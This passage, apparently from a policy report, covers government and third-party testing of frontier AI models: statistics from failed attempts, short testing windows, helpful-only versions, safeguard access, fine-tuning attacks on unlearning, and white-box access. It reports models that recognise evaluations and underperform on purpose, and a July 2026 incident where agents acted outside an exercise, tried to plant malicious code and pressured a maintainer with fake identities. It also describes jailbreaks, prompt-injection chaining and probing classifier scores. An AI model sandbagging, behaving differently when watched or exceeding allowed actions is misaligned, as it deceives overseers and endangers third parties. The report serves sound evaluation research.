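(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

After ten failures and no success, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 26 percent. To bring the bound down to 1 percent, they need n failures in a row, where 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, they need 299. For long runs of failures, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of failures.

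Developers' own tests have used more attempts, though still far fewer than 299. Anthropic reported hacking results over 30 attempts per task in its system card (a published report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. If all 30 attempts at a task fail, the upper bound on the success rate falls to 9.5 percent. Even a 1 percent success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

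The arithmetic also applies to unwanted behaviour. In 2026, UK AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Claude Mythos 5, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who made only ten runs would have seen nothing wrong about four times in ten. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more extreme case, a model that plants a security flaw about once per million coding requests. Testers would need about three million clean results to rule that out, and the model would have plenty of chances to do it once in public use.

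Testers cannot solve this problem by pooling failures across tasks. o1 failed 22 Cybench tasks ten times each, for a total of 220 failures, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so the upper bound on its success rate for each task is still 26 percent.

The attempts may not be independent either. If a broken tool causes all ten failures, they are no more informative than one. During the Sonnet exercise, the agent sometimes obtained the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. UK AISI staff found these cases by hand and counted them as successes. UK AISI also acknowledged that it might have recorded some technical breakdowns in its software tests as failures by the model.

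### What the failures do not cover

The 1 percent bound applies only to the prompts, tools and limits that the testers used, so 300 attempts without a particular tool would not show what the model can do with it. In the biology tests, the upgraded Sonnet without extra tools scored well below human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. When US AISI gave it a Python interpreter with biology software, comparable to the help the experts had been allowed, it scored slightly better than they had.

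The limit of 100 messages may also have hidden some of o1's ability, because o1 kept solving Cybench tasks late in its allowance, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. The upgraded Sonnet's success rate, by contrast, fell by less than one percentage point when US AISI counted only successes within 50 messages. Both institutes also spent much less on running the models than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks, so a better-funded attacker might get further. UK AISI wrote that it could not say how high o1's hacking ability went.

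Testers learn more from a failure if they find out where the agent gets stuck. According to US AISI and UK AISI's full report on Sonnet, British staff returned to three tasks that the model had failed and gave it hints or corrected its course. On one network task, the model found every device and made a correct plan, but could not carry the plan out even with help. On another task, it failed to write a working attack even after staff had supplied the method and part of the code. Failures despite this help are better evidence of a real gap in ability than more unaided failures would be. For o1, UK AISI wrote that more of this manual work would have been useful if there had been time.

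Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty. When UK AISI examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being in an evaluation in 16.6 percent of the scenarios, against 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained why the model rarely deceived anyone in its tests. Apollo also found evidence that the model did worse on purpose when it saw clues that a high score would lead to the removal of its abilities. Statistics based on failed attempts are reliable only if future attempts resemble past ones, so they do not cover a model that behaves differently once the test is over.

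If a treaty banned AI models with a certain ability, inspectors could catch a violation by getting a model to show that ability once, provided they found the right prompt and tools in the time they had. The only test evidence that a country had complied would be its models' failure to show the ability.

### How long testers have had

Since 2024, developers and testers have sometimes disclosed how long access lasted. According to Anthropic's system card, UK AISI received an early copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic launched the model a week later, on 29 September. Anthropic acknowledged that the testers had sent their findings on "fairly short notice", and UK AISI described its work as preliminary. Charnock and colleagues report that access to Claude Sonnet 4 also lasted one week.

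Most of the other figures below come from the list in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes developers' and testers' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only some of the entries. The list also leaves out tests whose length nobody disclosed, so its figures may not be typical of the industry.

| Model and release date | Tester | Access before release |
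|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, October and December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | External testers | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 4 weeks, with 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
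| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None |

Testing windows did not grow steadily as models became more capable. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close to the European code's 20 business days. UK AISI's windows for Anthropic's models shrank from eight days to three working days within three months, and later to nothing for Mythos 5.1. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 now allows up to 30 days for the models it covers.

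Even these figures can overstate the time for testing. Testers have to set up the model at the start of the window, and they have to report before it ends if their findings are to affect the release. As Ticong points out, tests after the launch can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change its safeguards before release.

### What more weeks would buy

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If these show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two on a second tier, in which they adapt prompts to the model, develop new attacks and bring in some experts. The deepest tier takes several weeks and includes full testing by experts and sometimes experiments that measure how much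 the model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search. With one week of access, the institute can run the automated tests but doesn't have time to follow up on a surprising result.

Extra weeks matter less for running more attempts than for work that people have to do, such as reading logs, finding out that a tool is broken, or trying a different design of agent. In both 2024 exercises, UK AISI tried only one type of agent on its hacking tasks. Computers can run hundreds of attempts side by side, and the limit is often money. US AISI found that taking o1's most common answer over 20 tries brought it level with human experts on 33 questions about molecular cloning, a method of copying DNA. Because of the cost, it did not repeat this on a set of 600 questions.

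Developers run into the same difficulty with their own models. On one of Anthropic's internal sets of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings for the older model. An outside tester who gets a new model for a week has little chance to notice and correct such a problem.

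UK AISI saves time by designing and reviewing its tests, and even drafting its report, before the model arrives. This works for risks the institute already expects but is less useful when a model does something new. Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

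Developers object that longer windows tie up staff and delay releases, and that the model keeps changing while outsiders test it. The evidence on how much those changes matter is mixed. Anthropic found no significant differences between the early copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it shared and the released version, at least in the kinds of behaviour that it and the outside testers had studied. But when Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 train a simulated four-legged robot, an earlier copy of the model reached Anthropic's threshold score, while the final model's best attempt got only about a third of the way to it. The version of o1 that the institutes tested also had faults that a later version might not have had.

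UK AISI has considered a way to address both objections. Testers would do most of their work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the final one. They could then run the automated tests on the final version and look more closely wherever the scores had changed. This would move the slow work ahead of the last weeks of development, when a delay hurts the developer most. How similar the proxy must be is an open question, and testers would still need proof that the final version they receive is the one the developer releases.

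## Versions without safeguards, and a view of the safeguards

The joint tests of 2024 mostly measured what models could do. A developer may still release a model with dangerous knowledge and rely on safeguards to keep users from reaching it. The risk then depends on how well the safeguards work, which is hard to judge from the finished product alone. During 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers study the safeguards from the inside and, in some tests, use models with the safeguards switched off.

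OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's project with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and run code for a user, in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks, and the institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

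### Layers of protection

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent describes several layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions on dual-use topics. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a monitor, also a reasoning model, compares the content with OpenAI's categories of dangerous information and determines whether the user can see it. OpenAI also uses software and human reviewers to find users who seem to be working towards a biological weapon, and bans their accounts.

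In OpenAI's own tests, the fast classifier caught 96 percent of the conversations about biology, but roughly a quarter of what it flagged was on other topics. The monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material in a set of deliberately hard examples, some of which an earlier version had misclassified. The monitor checks only what the classifier passes on, so it cannot catch anything the classifier misses.

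A tester who has only the finished product usually cannot tell which layer stopped a request. If the monitor blocks nearly everything, for example, people outside the company might not notice that the model's own refusals are weak until someone gets past the monitor. OpenAI therefore let UK AISI turn off some protections during testing and examine the others separately.

It also turned off the system that bans accounts. Otherwise, testers who do their job well soon lose their accounts. When OpenAI sent two days of outside testers' traffic through its normal review process, its staff banned every active tester.

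### What a helpful-only version shows

When a model gives no useful answer to a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing. The difference matters because a new jailbreak can suddenly undo a refusal but can't supply missing knowledge. Testers can tell which it is by putting the same question to a helpful-only version of the model, which is built not to refuse.

SecureBio, an outside group that tests models' knowledge of biology, tested both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5. The ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. In one test, the agent had to write code that designs DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1, so the ordinary version failed because it refused. In another, the agent had to automate a DNA assembly procedure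 on a laboratory robot. The helpful-only version scored only 0.15, against 0.22 for people, which suggests that the model's ability was limited. Testers with only the ordinary version would have recorded two failures and could not have told which one reflected a lack of ability.

Testing a helpful-only version can still understate a model's knowledge. On SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored 43 percent and the ordinary version 54 percent, with few or no refusals. Both scored 48 percent on questions about molecular biology. The two versions were trained differently, which may have affected more than how often they refuse. To measure the most a model can do, testers should therefore run both versions and use the higher score.

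The helpful-only version is also a poor guide to how the public version behaves. In tests that Apollo Research designed to provoke deception, the helpful-only GPT-5 acted deceptively in 28 percent of attempts, and the ordinary version did so in about 4 percent.

Developers guard these versions closely because anyone who stole one would have no refusals to overcome. Even so, they have often given CAISI these versions or something similar.

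Anthropic supplied a range of configurations, from a model with no protection to one with every safeguard in place. Testers could begin with the unprotected model and add protections as they learned. They also used the helpful-only version to judge how harmful an answer was. Some jailbreaks get past a model's refusals but degrade its answers, so the instructions it gives would not work. Comparing the jailbroken model's answer with the helpful-only version's shows how much real help the attacker got.

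### Scores, policies and the monitor's reasoning

Anthropic gave the institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores. A classifier typically rates how likely an input or output is to be harmful, and the software blocks anything above a set threshold. An ordinary user learns only whether the software blocked the request. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two blocked requests score 0.99 and 0.51. The user sees the same result for both, but a small change in wording might let the second one through. With the scores, a tester can see how close an input came to the threshold and look for whole topics where the margin is thin.

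OpenAI's monitor produces written reasoning before it reaches a decision, and UK AISI could read that reasoning. If the monitor lets a dangerous answer through, the reasoning can help show why. The monitor may have misinterpreted the conversation and need more training, or it may have correctly applied a policy that has a gap and needs to be rewritten.

Testers have to know a company's policy to recognise such a gap, and both companies shared theirs. In a separate exercise, specialists with doctorates in relevant fields sent OpenAI 179 conversations with ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. A tester who doesn't know the rules cannot predict which OpenAI will do.

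Anthropic also gave testers descriptions of how its safeguards were built and of weaknesses it already knew about, so they didn't have to rediscover those weaknesses. Both companies also provided prototypes, so testers could attack a safeguard before any customer relied on it.

Most of this access falls short of white-box access. The testers could see and control much of the system around the model, but neither company reported letting them inspect the model's activations or have a copy of its weights.

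A tester who reads the scores and cannot be banned can establish that a weakness exists, but not how likely an outsider without these privileges is to find it. OpenAI made this point about its own results, saying it expected that anyone developing UK AISI's strongest attacks on the public product would trigger many warnings and eventually lose their account. That is reassuring only if the bans work against someone who uses many accounts. OpenAI had measures against this but published no figures on how often they succeed.

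### What the testers found

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's software, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.

The most serious findings were universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many harmful requests. In four rounds of testing, which began on an older model, UK AISI found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported fixing all seven. On GPT-5, UK AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI's monitor still flagged the resulting answers. One method got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the system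 card.

FAR.AI, a research group, had less success against GPT-5. It spent 80 hours over one week attacking the model and found no method that got past every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. This fits the view that deeper access uncovers more but does not prove it, because UK AISI also had months of practice on the same family of safeguards.

CAISI's main finding concerned a different danger, that an attacker could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked it again after release. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. But when CAISI combined them with a technique for misleading the AI itself, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that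 session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The institutes testing Anthropic's safeguards found weaknesses before and after deployment. Most led to specific fixes, but one universal jailbreak exposed a problem with the overall design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The institutes also built software that improves attacks automatically, which had recently turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic did not publish how many weaknesses the institutes found, how often the attacks worked or how long the fixes took.

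### The developers' own accounts

Nearly all of these details come from the companies whose products the institutes tested. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long. It confirms that both companies gave the institute "in-depth model access", including tools and non-public details of safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), does the same. OpenAI also made public UK AISI's judgement that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger.

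The basic facts are probably right, since both governments endorsed the posts and could have objected to a false claim. The bigger concern is which flaws the posts include, because a company has much more reason to describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix. Publishing the full findings would help attackers, but the institutes could have published how many serious weaknesses were still unfixed at release without explaining any of them.

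No one set a standard in advance that the products had to meet. OpenAI's own advisory group judged whether the safeguards were good enough for release, using an internal report that the public saw only in summary. The institutes' findings helped OpenAI improve its products, but neither institute certified that the products met any requirements. UK AISI still works this way. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

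### Repair and inspection

The arrangement works well for fixing flaws because both the developer and the tester gain when the tester finds one. A developer that wants a flaw fixed will point testers to its weakest component, build special versions for them and explain the design. If a finding could bring a penalty under a treaty, the same developer would have reason not to disclose its weak points.

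Several useful features of the 2025 work would be problems in an inspection. The product kept changing while UK AISI tested it because the aim was to repair it, but an inspector has to reach a finding about a fixed version. UK AISI also told OpenAI how its attacks worked so that OpenAI could block them. An inspector who did this would be helping the inspected party prepare for the next test. OpenAI supplied the biological queries that both institutes used to test the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent. This is sensible when the developer knows best which requests its filters should stop, but a party to a treaty could choose queries that its system already handles well.

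The helpful-only version raises a similar difficulty, because only the developer can supply it. A party that wanted to hide a banned ability could hand over a version that it had trained to do badly. An inspector could not detect this from the score alone, since GPT-5's helpful-only version did worse than the ordinary one on some tests without any sign of bad faith. METR faced a mild form of this problem when it evaluated GPT-5, because its conclusions depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR accepted the assurance along with other evidence, but a treaty inspector would need a way to check it.

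How far these objections apply depends on what the treaty limits. Governments that fear terrorists more than each other might agree that every public model must have strong protection against biological misuse. Joint testing like that of 2025 could serve them well, because they would all want the safeguards to work. But even perfect safeguards on a public model would not show that a government had kept a treaty limiting what the parties themselves may build. Safeguards restrict customers, but the developer still has the version without them, and a government may be able to order the developer to hand it over.

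### The incident of July 2026

Testing with reduced safeguards can cause harm. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, on simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The developers had allowed AISI to switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Both settings were common in tests meant to find the most a model can do.

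UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet during ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers, who refused, into approving it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

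Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026).

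The testers had deliberately given the agents an internet connection, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. UK AISI had told them which simulated networks to attack but not what they could do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside the exercise in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

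Another possible explanation is that the agents thought everything they met was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results, so choosing a different model would not remove the risk.

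UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them.

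Outside Britain, OpenAI responded by promising to review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and lowered safeguards. In October, American agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA published voluntary guidance on securing test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Developers now have a stronger reason to ask how well a tester can contain a model before removing its safeguards. A treaty inspectorate that wanted to test for a banned hacking ability would also have to show that it could contain the model, and a party with something to hide could use containment as an excuse to delay the test.

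## Fine-tuning, internal states and weights

The government testers of 2025 had helpful-only versions and could switch filters off, but they still studied the models by sending and reading text. A developer can also let testers read the probabilities behind a model's answers, train the model further, or inspect and change the calculations inside it. Casper and colleagues made the first full case for this deeper access in 2024. As far as the public knew then, outside testers of the leading closed models could only query them and read some documentation.

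Their central argument is that harmless answers to a limited number of queries don't guarantee harmless answers to the inputs nobody tried, which are far too numerous to search. Llama 3, a model family that Meta lets anyone download, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁰² different inputs of 20 tokens. By comparison, the visible universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles. Models also increasingly identify situations as likely tests, which further weakens evidence from behaviour alone.

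### Output probabilities

Reading a model's probabilities takes one query, even for a dangerous one-word answer that the model gives only once in a thousand tries. Sampling takes far more if a tester wants to measure that rate to within about a tenth of its value. With n independent samples and a true rate p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

Setting this to 0.1 with p = 0.001 gives n ≈ 99,900.

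To find the probability of a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole answer is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. A tester sampling answers would see that exact text about once in 1,250 tries, but can get its probability immediately by writing the answer out and having the server score it.

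This works only if the server will score text the tester supplies, as well as text the model generates. The result is also a lower bound, because a model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings and the tester has scored only one.

Probabilities help with ordinary tests too. On a multiple-choice question, a plain score records only whether the model was right, but the probability it assigned to the right answer shows how close it came. Charnock and colleagues point out that using these probabilities reduces random variation in results. That would help an institute that has a week for testing and only a few dozen questions.

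### Fine-tuning

A tester fine-tunes a model on examples of the behaviour being tested, such as technical questions with full answers. If the model has an ability that its safety training suppressed, a few examples may be enough to bring it back. Fine-tuning changes the weights that cause the suppression, so the tester does not have to find a prompt that gets around it.

Testers do not have to adjust every weight. A common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a large table of weights W unchanged, trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. This makes fine-tuning cheap both for testers and for anyone who has stolen the weights.

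In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), including researchers from UK AISI, measured how much such changes reveal. They started with a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, which correctly answered 70 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous biology, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. They then applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest of the model intact. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

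They ran 11 attacks on each model to recover the lost knowledge. Five searched for a helpful input, and six changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
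| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting scored best overall on the researchers' measure, which rewards removing dangerous knowledge without harming the model's other abilities. A tester who could only give the model inputs would have concluded that the method had worked almost perfectly, but changing the model brought nearly all of the knowledge back.

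The fine-tuning was light, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only "tamper attack resistance" held up well, but it made the model's writing much less fluent. Even with that method, the most effective change to the model raised the score by eight points.

So little training seems unlikely to have taught the model a whole field like biology, but testers can check by giving the same training to a model that was never trained on the subject. If that model still scores near 25 percent, the training uncovered knowledge the first model already had.

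The team also asked whether fine-tuning could help testers anticipate input attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. UK AISI then supplied its own attack, which it kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. Testers can therefore treat the fine-tuned score as a cautious estimate of how much knowledge a clever prompt might recover, but not as an upper limit, because the secret attack recovered more on five models.

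All 65 models came from one small model, and many were successive versions from the same training run, so they provide much less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. They found broadly similar results with nine other versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

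Since then, researchers have tried to make such tests comparable. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that tests many attacks and defences using the same procedure. It measures how readily an altered model complies with harmful requests and how capable it remains, because an attack that removes the refusals but ruins the answers achieves little. According to the paper, researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past several years.

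Testing a fine-tuned version can also overstate the danger from a closed model. It measures what someone able to retrain the model could do, which may be more than a customer who can only send text could achieve. The fine-tuned result is the right one to use if the developer sells fine-tuning, if someone might steal the weights, or if the concern is what the developer or its government could do with the model.

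### Activations and gradients

A model's activations change with every input, so they can show what information the model has extracted from a text before it answers. Testers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. They feed the model many inputs of two kinds, record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h, and fit a formula such as

probability of the first kind = σ(w · h + b),

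where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They then see whether the formula can sort inputs it has not met before.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to please conservatives or liberals. The tester can query the model and compare its answers for a slant, but may ask the wrong questions. If the tester can also see the model's activations, they can check whether any classifier can use them to tell the two groups of users apart. If none can, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to users' politics.

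A probe may fail to detect information in a model's activations because the probe is too simple or reads the wrong layer. Even when a probe shows that the information is present, the model may not act on it. Testers can investigate this by altering the activations and observing how the model's behavior changes. In principle, they could find the activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and check whether the model then behaves worse.

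Testers can use gradients to stress-test a model by pushing its activations directly toward a forbidden answer. This works because activations are continuous numbers. Text comes in whole tokens, so a tester who changes the prompt instead has to search among substitutions. Any text affects the model's answer by changing its activations, so a model that resists a wide range of direct changes is more likely to resist prompts that nobody has tried. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. In their biology experiments, models that failed under changed activations also tended to fail under input attacks, and the activation changes took less computing to find than the input attacks. But a failure under changed activations does not prove that any real prompt could cause the same failure.

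### What an interface can provide

Nearly all of this work is possible while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The table below follows the analysis by Casper and colleagues.

| What the tester wants to do | What the developer must provide | Possible without a copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how likely a rare answer is | Output probabilities | Yes |
| Bring out suppressed abilities | Fine-tuning | Yes |
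| Search for harmful inputs efficiently | Gradients | Yes |
| Probe or alter internal states | Activations, with the ability to change them | Yes |
| Run the model on the tester's own computers | The weights | No |

Each "yes" in the table depends on the developer building the interface. OpenAI has sold fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an API, so one row of the table has been available commercially. Building an interface that was secure and flexible enough for all four kinds of work was still an open research problem in 2024. Charnock and colleagues also specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning for testers. A service that screens its customers' training data for harmful material could reject the examples a tester needs.

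An interface is more practical for a small institute because the developer supplies the computers. A tester can do little with the weights of a leading model without a large cluster of chips and people who know how to run it. Testers also need documents and help from the developer's engineers. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and a tester with a week of access has no time to repeat that search.

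The drawback is that testers must trust the developer's software. If the server returned activations from a different model or skipped part of a fine-tuning job, testers might not notice.

### What the government institutes received

In the only refusal on the public record, Britain asked for weights in 2023 and the companies said no. Public evidence about the other forms of access is harder to find. The institutes' accounts of the 2024 joint tests describe prompts and agents, and the companies' accounts of the 2025 work mention neither activations nor weights. Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box testing of a closed model by outsiders as of January 2026.

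Judging by these sources, white-box testing was probably not routine, but they do not show that developers refused it. An institute may never have asked for it, or may have received access it agreed not to disclose. The 2024 American memoranda are secret, and UK AISI's description of its 2025 access, "in-depth model access", could cover many arrangements.

It is even less clear whether any government institute has fine-tuned a closed model before its release. Developers have offered fine-tuning to outsiders at various times, and an institute could have bought it like any other customer for certain models already on sale, but neither fact establishes that an institute has done it before release. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors always state what access they had, because readers cannot otherwise judge a test that finds no problem. Until the institutes do so consistently, readers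 have no good reason to assume that such a test involved more than querying the model.

Institutes can practise the deeper methods on models whose weights anyone can download, as UK AISI's researchers did with Llama 3. In February 2026, the best of these models trailed closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench*. Lessons about the methods should carry over to closed models, but the test results may not, because another company will have trained its model on different data and suppressed different abilities.

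### Claude in a classified setting

Two American projects came closer to the access Britain had wanted in 2023. The first began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. NNSA specialists tried to get the model to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

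This removed one obstacle that British testers had faced, because the NNSA's staff could ask about real weapons instead of harmless substitutes. But the testing that Anthropic and Axios describe is red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and they can do that entirely through queries. The classified setting also doesn't show who held the weights, since officials may have only connected to someone else's servers. Claude 3 Sonnet had been on public sale since March 2024, so it was already released when the NNSA began testing it.

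After a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a defence together. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, at a classification level that Anthropic staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and applied it to conversations with Claude. In preliminary tests, the classifier separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the developers validated it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and that the NNSA checked whether it had judged test prompts correctly. The government mainly contributed its knowledge of weapons, and officials did not need to examine Claude's weights or internal states for this work.

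### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The second project did put weights on a government machine. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, could use the model.

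They used it much as the public uses ChatGPT. Vox reports that scientists typed questions at their desks on a system with no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among the research topics. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear security work, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

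These announcements describe officials using o3, but none mentions a right to inspect, fine-tune or copy it. A computer has to load a model's weights into memory to run it, so somebody with full control of Venado could in principle record activations, calculate gradients or copy the files. Encryption or the design of OpenAI's software might prevent this, and the contract might forbid it.

Los Alamos had separately helped OpenAI test models, including work with laboratory biologists on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. This was ordinary testing and did not depend on having the weights on Venado. o3 was also already public, as OpenAI had released it in April 2025.

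The installation weakens the companies' 2023 argument that putting weights on government computers would give thieves another target. Two years later, OpenAI accepted that risk for a guarded, isolated machine belonging to its own government. It also had something to gain, as Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration. Whether a developer will share its weights evidently depends on who is asking, how securely they can store the weights and what they plan to do with them. Los Alamos wanted to use the model for research, which is a much easier request to grant than an inspector's request to look for faults.

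In a more recent case, an American official confirmed in June 2026 that intelligence agencies and Anthropic had used a Mythos model to test the government's classified computer systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The model identified vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had said at a hearing that month that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official cautioned that finding a vulnerability so quickly did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. Here too, by using the model, the agencies learned something important about what it could do, and they could have done so without seeing its activations.

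### Whether queries are enough

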